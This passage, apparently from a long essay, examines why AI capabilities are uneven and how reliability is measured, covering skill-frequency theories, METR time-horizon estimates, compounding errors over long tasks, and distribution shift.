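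Real language models fit this theory less neatly. The researchers recorded the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. Loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but loss on most fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them takes several skills. The losses also didn't split clearly into learned and unlearned groups. When the researchers tried to sort a model's predictions into skills automatically, the frequencies of those skills roughly followed the expected power law, a result they call tentative.

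Partly learned tasks could explain some of the inconsistency between runs. A model that had each skill either completely or not at all would fail the same tasks every time, like agent A in the earlier example. A model with only some of the skills an answer needs might give the right token a probability of 60%. Because it picks tokens partly at random, it would succeed on some runs and fail on others, like agent B.

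The frequency condition also applies outside text. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) examined a program that learns board games and found that the frequency of board positions follows a power law in Connect Four and Pentago.

### Newer accounts of the order

Later work also treats skills as separate but disputes the order and pace of learning. In Michaud and colleagues' account, a network learns all its skills at once, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to how often it is used. If the kth skill's use is proportional to 1/k², the hundredth skill takes 100 times as many training steps as the tenth. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in direct proportion to the number of steps. The hundredth skill then takes only ten times as long as the tenth, so rare skills lag much less. The paper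 finds the Domino model's scaling exponents closer to published results, but doesn't present the model as a full description.

Skills can also depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and experiments in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. On this view, a model can learn a rare skill early if its parts are common, and may not learn a common skill until late if it has many parts.

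The theory by Majumdar, whose reliability ceiling came up earlier, does without a list of skills. It describes tasks by the statistical dependencies among the tokens of their outputs. Many tasks share some of these patterns, while others belong to a single family of tasks. Majumdar assumes that the strength of the patterns falls as a power law and derives a formula for the loss:

loss = max(error from limited size, error from limited data) + floor.

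The loss depends on whichever is scarcer, model size or data, so making a model larger won't help if it is short of data. A rare task isn't necessarily short of data, because the model can also learn from common tasks that share the rare task's patterns. The tasks at risk are both rare and unlike any others.

The same theory implies that closing one gap in a model's skills can widen another. Extra training on one task shifts the model's capacity towards that task's patterns, and Majumdar shows that performance on another task suffers more when the two have less in common. Like the other accounts, this one assumes power laws, and Majumdar supports it with derivations and two small numerical illustrations.

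### A model that can't solve the easiest puzzle

Nobody can list everything in a large language model's training text, so it is hard to show that the model failed on a case because that case was rare. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* by training a model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, and wrote each solution as a sequence of tokens, with 16 for the starting board followed by one for each move. The model, a small version of the GPT design behind ChatGPT, learned to imitate these sequences.

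The model failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the training set covered about 0.00001% of them. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

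Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million probably contains none. Every training solution passes through an almost solved position just before the end, but the model never saw that position written out as a starting board, so it learned to finish puzzles only after a long series of moves.

The test of 3,000 random boards had the same gap as the training data, with about a one in a thousand chance of including a board within 20 moves of the solution. Testing more random boards would have made the 99.9% figure more precise without exposing the problem, which Bhatia found by choosing boards deliberately. Once someone has noticed the problem, the fairly obvious fix is to add easy boards to the training data, since the algorithm that produced the data can solve those too.

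The puzzle involved no reinforcement learning, so it illustrates only the effect of rare inputs. It also exaggerates that effect, because a large language model is trained on text about easy problems as well as hard ones and can use what it learns from related tasks, while a model trained on a single puzzle has no related tasks to learn from.

### Practice on answers that software can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics, where the program can compare an answer with the known one, and for code, where it can run tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress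 in these two fields. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

Frequency still matters at this stage, but developers now set it by deciding which problems to include. A skill that is rare on the internet can become common in training if someone writes a few thousand problems and a program to check the answers. Skills without such a program improve only through what carries over from training on other skills. The model also learns little from problems it never solves, because there is no success to reinforce.

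Some evidence on timing fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared reasoning models with earlier models on four measures of capability. On three of them, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast. Heavier reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time, but so did longer written reasoning and more computing power per question, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth measure, a benchmark called WeirdML. It consists of unusual machine-learning problems that software marks, so automatic marking doesn't by itself guarantee faster progress.

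Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may make models' skills more uneven, because it improves them on particular tasks, and that broader pretraining data may make their skills more even. They propose that developers could test this by measuring unevenness at each stage of training.

### Where research agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human intervention 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems and 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

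In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate. That is too high, because the 75% also includes any task that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

The gap doesn't match the divide between checkable and uncheckable work either. Software can test code for serving models fairly directly, yet agents did much worse at writing it than at watching for trouble in a training run. Rarity may be part of the reason, since few organisations serve models on OpenAI's scale and much of their code is private. The coding tasks may also be longer or harder.

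Agents improved quickly on longer work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they completed without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the success rate grew 2.7-fold on the longer tasks and doubled on the shorter ones, so the weaker area was catching up. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned what agents were good at and delegated more of it, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

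### Tests of judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found a sharper contrast between checkable work and judgment. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. Examples include finding security flaws, making programs faster and recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. The same agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent.

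AI systems' strengths have surprised even specialists. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler, imperfectly but better than most people expected. Such projects would take a person working alone weeks or months. Both had very exact specifications, which gave the agents a lot to check their work against.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR researchers scored. The staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5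 in September.

These results fit the account based on checkable rewards, since no program can check whether a proposed evaluation would be useful. But METR's staff are a small group of specialists judging work in their own field, and their standards may be high. How badly the models did depends on how many proposals from human researchers would meet those standards. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

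The need for tasks that are easy to mark affects benchmarks as well as training. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can score, so they choose clear-cut ones and leave out much of the mess of real work. These tasks are also the easiest to train on, so average benchmark scores tend to rise faster than performance at work in general, even if nobody trains on the test itself. Naam uses this to explain why agents seem to handle much shorter tasks in company data than in forecasts based on benchmarks.

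### Putting a number on unevenness

Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness relative to people, so OpenAI's 79% and 25% count as jagged in their sense only if human researchers find the two jobs about equally hard. Their jaggedness index is the spread of a model's scores across skills, with each score measured in standard deviations from the human average. They cap each score, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't dominate the index. A model that is above people by the same amount at every skill, or below them by the same amount, has an index of 0.

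The two tasks in their example are AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations from the human average.

| | AIME, out of 15 | ARC-AGI-1 | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (+1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
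| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (+2.29) | 75% (+0.47) | 0.91 |

The index fell because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics. The older model already had 13 of the 15 points in mathematics, which left little room for improvement. A model with full marks on both tests would be 2.50 and 1.57 standard deviations above the human averages and would have an index of 0.47. Part of the decline therefore comes from the limits of the tests and would appear even if the model were improving rapidly on harder mathematics problems.

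The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Morris and colleagues describe profiles based on human cognitive abilities, practical skills or what people use AI for. A cognitive profile has only ten or twenty categories, which makes it easy to read but still hides narrow failures in averages. One European list of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. A profile that detailed could show many of the gaps, but someone would have to test both people and models on every entry.

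### How quickly known gaps close

The strongest evidence against a lasting lag comes from measured gaps that have since narrowed. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's verified scores of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

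Eight months after models failed at a task that people could do, one model could do it perfectly under favourable conditions. Gemini also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-1, from 41% to 75% in one generation. If every gap closed at this speed, rare failures would be a temporary inconvenience.

Some of the original gap came from how people ran the test. The same GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points higher with a different set-up. OpenAI also reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, scored higher with two settings that let it keep its previous reasoning and compress a long history. Hakim similarly found that shorter answers recovered much of what larger models had lost. A low score can mean that a model lacks a skill, or that the software around it interferes with a skill it has. Fixing the software is usually much cheaper than adding a missing skill.

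### Gaps nobody has measured

Publishing a test shows developers that a weakness exists and gives them a way to mark attempts and a reason to train models on similar tasks. Tasks that were rare and unmarked in training then become common and marked. If that is why scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly, the rise is little evidence of progress on weaknesses that no test covers. If scores rose mainly because models became better at learning unfamiliar things, those weaknesses should be shrinking too. Public scores alone can't separate these explanations, and both may be partly right.

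A new test gives some indication of whether skills carry over, because nobody has had a chance to practise for it. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, models had made great progress on the first ARC-AGI test but scored almost nothing on the new one, so their skill at the old puzzles evidently hadn't carried over. However, designers of such tests look for tasks that people can do and models can't, and a low first score partly reflects that choice of tasks. The score shows that large gaps still existed in March, but not how common they were.

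Watching ordinary use is also a slow way to find unmeasured gaps. In the example with 1,000 skills, a developer whose model has the top 100 will see about five failures in 1,000 random requests. Fixing the five missing skills behind them removes at most about 5% of the remaining failures and leaves 895 skills at zero. The 500th skill comes up about once in 411,000 requests. Developers with hundreds of millions of users receive that many requests, but someone or something has to recognise the failure, and some failures, such as plausible wrong answers to unusual questions, may be hard to notice.

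METR's judgment tests can help separate the two explanations, because they cover a gap that researchers have measured but software still can't mark. If models reach human level on them as fast as they improved on ARC-AGI-3, then general progress, or a new training method that doesn't need automatic marking, can close gaps that developers can't easily train for. If scores on code keep climbing while the judgment scores stay low, that would suggest that the gains came mostly from automatic marking.

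## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent with every skill a job needs can still fail at a long one, because it can make a mistake at any of many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the result. The agent then completes all n steps with probability p^n. For a 100-step task, that is about 37% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 90% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

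An agent that succeeds at each step with probability p has an even chance of completing n steps when p^n = 0.5. That works out to 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Pessimists can therefore argue that even a small error rate makes long tasks likely to fail, while optimists can argue that a small fall in that rate makes much longer tasks possible.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measured tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Ord proposed that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of that work, called the hazard, stays the same however far the agent has got.

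A constant hazard gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its success rate on tasks of length t is 2^(−t/T). An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Setting the success rate to p and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

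t / T = ln p / ln 0.5.

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 3 h 52 min |
| 90% | 0.152 | 1 h 49 min |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 min |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Under the model, if the hazard halves every seven months, the horizons at 80%, 99% and every other success rate also double every seven months, but the stricter ones reach any given length later. Ord puts the delay behind the 50% horizon at about one year for 80% and four years for 99%, with two more years for each further nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on). At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports, each further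 nine would take about 13 months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a trading simulation run 30 times as fast, takes about eight hours. For most tasks, METR times skilled people and uses the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as the task's length. Researchers estimate the length of the rest.

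An agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is the S-shaped logistic curve. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. A smaller β flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons.

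A 12-hour horizon describes how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Measured horizons at 50% and 80%

The first estimates of GPT-5's time horizon, in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon. With a constant hazard rate, it would be 3.1 times as long, and the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes.

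In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. METR has since added newer models. The last column below is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 37 s | about 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 6 |
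| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

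Every ratio is above 3.1, so agents do worse on short tasks than their 50% horizons would suggest if the hazard rate were constant. The ratio doubled between o3 and Opus 4.6, which looked like a widening reliability gap, but the increase did not continue in later models.

### How much of the gap is real

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 had an even wider gap, with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Part of this gap came from a mistake that METR reported in March 2026. Its software had been penalising large values of β, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% horizon. The correction reduced the ratio between Opus 4.6's two horizons from almost 14 to about 10.

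Failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against a steep slope. To measure this effect, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, and the ratio between the two horizons dropped below 4.5. The failures on short tasks were real and matter to anyone who needs high reliability, but they also distort the estimate for long tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve.

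The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A task may look very long only because its tester was slow, and such overestimates inflate the 50% horizon of the best models, while underestimates lower the 80% horizon. METR's attempt to remove this noise gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6, though METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

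The suite also had too few long tasks. None of its tasks, about 230 in all, was over 30 hours, and leaving out the publicly available ones cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to fit almost any explanation of the gap.

The safest estimate of the ratio between the two horizons seems to be roughly four to six, and the rest of Opus 4.6's gap is probably due to noise and the choice of curve. When METR tested different curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, the curve that predicted results best gave every model the same β, and hence the same ratio. There is little reason so far to think that the ratio is growing.

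### Similar trends and no 99% figure

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at roughly the same rate, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant. Kwa and colleagues estimated doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew at least 240-fold and the 80% horizon about 300-fold. For software tasks that a program can grade, this is good evidence against the claim that reliability improves more slowly than average performance.

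METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't publish a 99% figure. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and it's hard to get reliable data on how long those take humans. Broken tasks would also distort the result more, just as wrong answer keys distort scores more when agents make few mistakes of their own.

Existing curves can't be reliably extrapolated to a 99% success rate. For Opus 4.6, a constant hazard with a half-life of 12 hours gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's logistic curve, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 19 seconds. Both fit the middle of the data tolerably well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a third curve whose 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one's, and concludes that horizons at this level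 are "deeply uncertain". METR's evidence on trends is therefore weak above the 80% level, and many uses need a success rate well above that.

### Does the hazard change during a task?

By February 2026, Ord no longer believed that the hazard was constant. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model's k was below 1, with most around 0.6, while the people who had tried the tasks had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout but about the same k.

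A failure rate that seems to fall during a task doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they go, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and that half of all tasks are easy. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same 40% chance of failure per hour, it would complete 36% of two-hour tasks, but it actually completes 45%, the average of 81% and 9%. The failure rate seems to fall, even though it's constant within every task, because most of the two-hour tasks it completes are easy.

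Agents' results look like a mixture of tasks with different success rates. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no amount of data on single attempts can show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises during a task. A logistic horizon curve with β below 1 fits all three equally well, depending on how much the tasks differ. Repeated attempts provide extra information. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 45% of one-hour tasks and completes 45% of two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, these shares are always equal, because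 two independent hours of the same difficulty carry the same risk whether they come from one task or two. If two successes on a task are more likely than one success on a task twice as long, the risk must grow faster than the length.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the original data. They did so for only three of five in the newer data when Zhao compared attempts made at different times, and for none of ten when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. In another analysis that Zhao cites, requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, whereas constant hazards would shorten it by a factor of 4.

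Zhao's test assumes that long tasks contain the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones, but Fithian (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI barely changed as the time humans needed rose from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An apparent rise in hazard could mean that agents' errors accumulate, or just that longer tasks are harder in ways that human time doesn't capture. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

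### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the plan and all the knowledge a long task required, so that the models only had to carry out simple steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the tasks went on. Long inputs explained only part of the decline. The models were also more likely to make a mistake when the record of their earlier work contained mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

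Larger models completed many more steps, but size alone didn't remove self-conditioning. Reasoning before answering reduced it. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect is weak evidence for a permanent limit. But the steps in these experiments were far simpler than debugging a large program.

Agents can also repair their mistakes, which the simple p^n formula leaves out. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage. Its success rate over 100 steps is about 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and fixed none of them.

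Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed attempts and found that the newer model recovered better from mistakes. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, released a year later, did so in 2 of 32. In another case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, made the problem worse by trying several times to move it, and finally rewrote the whole file correctly. Giving up early or submitting work without checking it accounted for 16 of o1's 32 failures, compared with 8 of GPT-4's 31. But o1 solved more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder.

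An agent has to notice an error to recover from it, and an error that produces no message can remain uncorrected until the end of the task. Kwa and colleagues found that agents had trouble judging their own solutions without tests or other clear feedback, and that they often guessed at facts they could have looked up. In one task, a document explained how to use a piece of software, but agents typically guessed the commands and read the document only after getting an error message.

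### Systematic and random error in long reasoning

Longer work may also change what kind of mistakes models make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by running the same tasks repeatedly and dividing the error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 120 has a squared error of 400, all of it from bias. A model that answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", so the first model has an incoherence of 0 and the second has 1.

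Incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Its relation to model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. A larger model can make fewer errors overall and still be more incoherent if its remaining errors are more random. Harder problems also tend to draw longer reasoning, so it is difficult to say how much of the rise in incoherence comes from length itself.

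Averaging many answers, or taking a vote, reduces scatter but not bias, which needs a different remedy. However, an agent on a long task often can't average its answers, because it has already acted on one, for example by sending an email or changing a database.

### Shorter horizons inside companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam compared horizons based on such tasks with OpenAI and Google data on how their agents perform in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the horizons predicted for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For 1 September, Naam's reconstruction of the predicted horizon for the best models was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also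 found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam's figures, including the 26.7 hours, come from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores to METR's scale, not from METR's own measurements. The index combines scores from many benchmarks. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubled every four months from that model's release in April, it would reach about 7 hours by September. That is far short of 26.7 hours but more than 30 times the companies' figures, so the conversion can't explain the whole gap.

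Using an 80% threshold also makes the gap larger. In October, OpenAI's agents had success rates of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is a long extrapolation, but it is close to Naam's 12 minutes. METR's June estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 was 11 hours 18 minutes, only about five times the 50% horizon from this rough calculation. The ratio would probably be larger for the newer models in use by October.

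One objection Naam answers is that some real tasks are impossible. Even a modest share of impossible tasks would shorten an 80% horizon considerably. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible regardless of length, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its odds of success on those other tasks must rise from 4:1 to 16:1. On METR's curve, that shortens the horizon by the same factor that separates the 50% and 80% horizons, which is about six for a typical model. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

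How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a few of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell below those based on the staff's times. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by how long their own researchers would need, a 12-minute task might take a contractor between one and four hours. That difference could account for much of Naam's gap, although the evidence comes from a handful of jobs.

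The short horizons still matter to the companies. Their alternative to an agent is an employee who knows the code, so the relevant time is how long that employee would take. METR itself found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including two of the newest, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

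### People fail on long tasks too

An 80% success rate is also hard for people to reach. In Kwa and colleagues' study, skilled testers succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the shortest tasks, which take up to 30 seconds, and in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. From METR's graph of the testers' results, Ord estimated that they succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks that take an hour and a half. With the Weibull exponent of 0.37, their 80% horizon would be about four minutes.

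By that measure, recent agents comfortably beat the testers at both the 50% and 80% success levels, but this may not hold for very long tasks. The testers' success rate fell slowly after an hour and a half and was still above 20% at 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard would have left it near 6%. People may be better than agents at correcting mistakes made hours earlier. But Ord points out that mixing testers of different ability would also flatten the curve, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does for agents.

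The testers' failures also affect the agents' scores. METR sets a task's length from successful attempts only, so a task that most testers failed can be rated as short as one that they all finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the lengths to account for failed attempts. Agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling times of those horizons changed by less than 10%.

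The testers worked on unfamiliar problems without the background that employees have, and a failed attempt had no consequences. An OpenAI engineer with two days for a job can ask a colleague, notice on the second morning that the plan was wrong, and start again. The testers' 51% and the agents' horizons therefore cannot show how often such an engineer would fail. To settle the dispute, employees and agents would have to attempt the same internal tasks under the same standard.

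## What happens when inputs differ from the test

Some of the gap between METR's horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google probably exists because a company's code and documents differ from anything in a public benchmark. Researchers call a difference between test inputs and real ones a distribution shift, and how much it lowers accuracy depends on what has changed.

### Four ways inputs can change

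Suppose a shop tests an agent on customer requests and then puts it to work. After Christmas, returns rise from a tenth of all requests to half, so the agent faces a new mix of familiar cases. A customer writes "I want my money back", which means the same as the test's "please refund this order" but is worded differently. The shop starts selling insurance, so the agent has to handle claims, which are unfamiliar content. A fraudster chooses inputs to exploit the agent, sending message after message until one makes it pay out.

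An agent is brittle if its performance drops sharply when a task is reworded. A drop on insurance claims may only mean that it knows little about insurance, although a fraudster can exploit either weakness.

### A new mix and the worst group

An average holds only for one mix of tasks, as agent A's fixed list of failures showed. If the shop's agent gets 98% of delivery questions right but only 60% of returns questions, its average falls when a larger share of questions are about returns, even though the agent hasn't changed.

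Worst-group accuracy is a system's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 60%. It is a useful guarantee because the average can't fall below it if only the mix of groups changes. But the guarantee depends on how the groups are defined. If a quarter of the returns are gifts and the agent fails all of those but gets 80% of the others right, it still scores 60% on returns. In a week when every return was a gift, it would score zero on them.

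In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on satellite photographs from 2002 to 2013, tested them on photographs from 2016 to 2018, and scored each one on the region of the world where it did worst. In this test, classifiers with higher average accuracy on data like the training data also did better in their worst region, with very little scatter across 162 models.

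### Image classifiers and new photographs

Accuracy on new data does not by itself show how robust a model is to the change, because a model that is better at everything will also be more accurate there. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One model falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on new data, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data but has lost almost three times as many percentage points.

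Their solution is effective robustness, the accuracy on new data beyond what accuracy on the original test predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on the original test).

The function β is the trend line through ordinary models. If that line predicts 68% for a model that scored 80% on the original test, and 80% for one that scored 90%, then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4.

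The group tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, models that label photographs from a large collection, under 213 conditions. One condition was a new set of photographs that other researchers gathered by the original procedure. All the ordinary models did worse on the new set, although people score about the same on both. A model's original score predicted its new score almost perfectly, so most models had an effective robustness near zero, meaning they did little or no better on the new set than their original scores predicted. Most techniques meant to make classifiers robust didn't help with natural changes like this.

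Some techniques raised effective robustness without making models more accurate on the new data. Training on deliberately distorted images raised effective robustness to small changes between video frames by an average of 6.7 points. But the models built on a standard network were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without the special training. They had lost so much accuracy on the original test that the trend line predicted an even lower score. Taori and colleagues therefore want any proposed remedy to raise accuracy on the new data as well.

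Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours. Again, models that did better on the original data generally did better on new data. The trends were close to straight lines once the researchers converted accuracies to a probit scale, which measures them in standard deviations of a bell curve. On that scale, an accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

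A straight line on a probit scale has an odd consequence for whether reliability lags. Suppose new data lower every model's score by half a unit on that scale.

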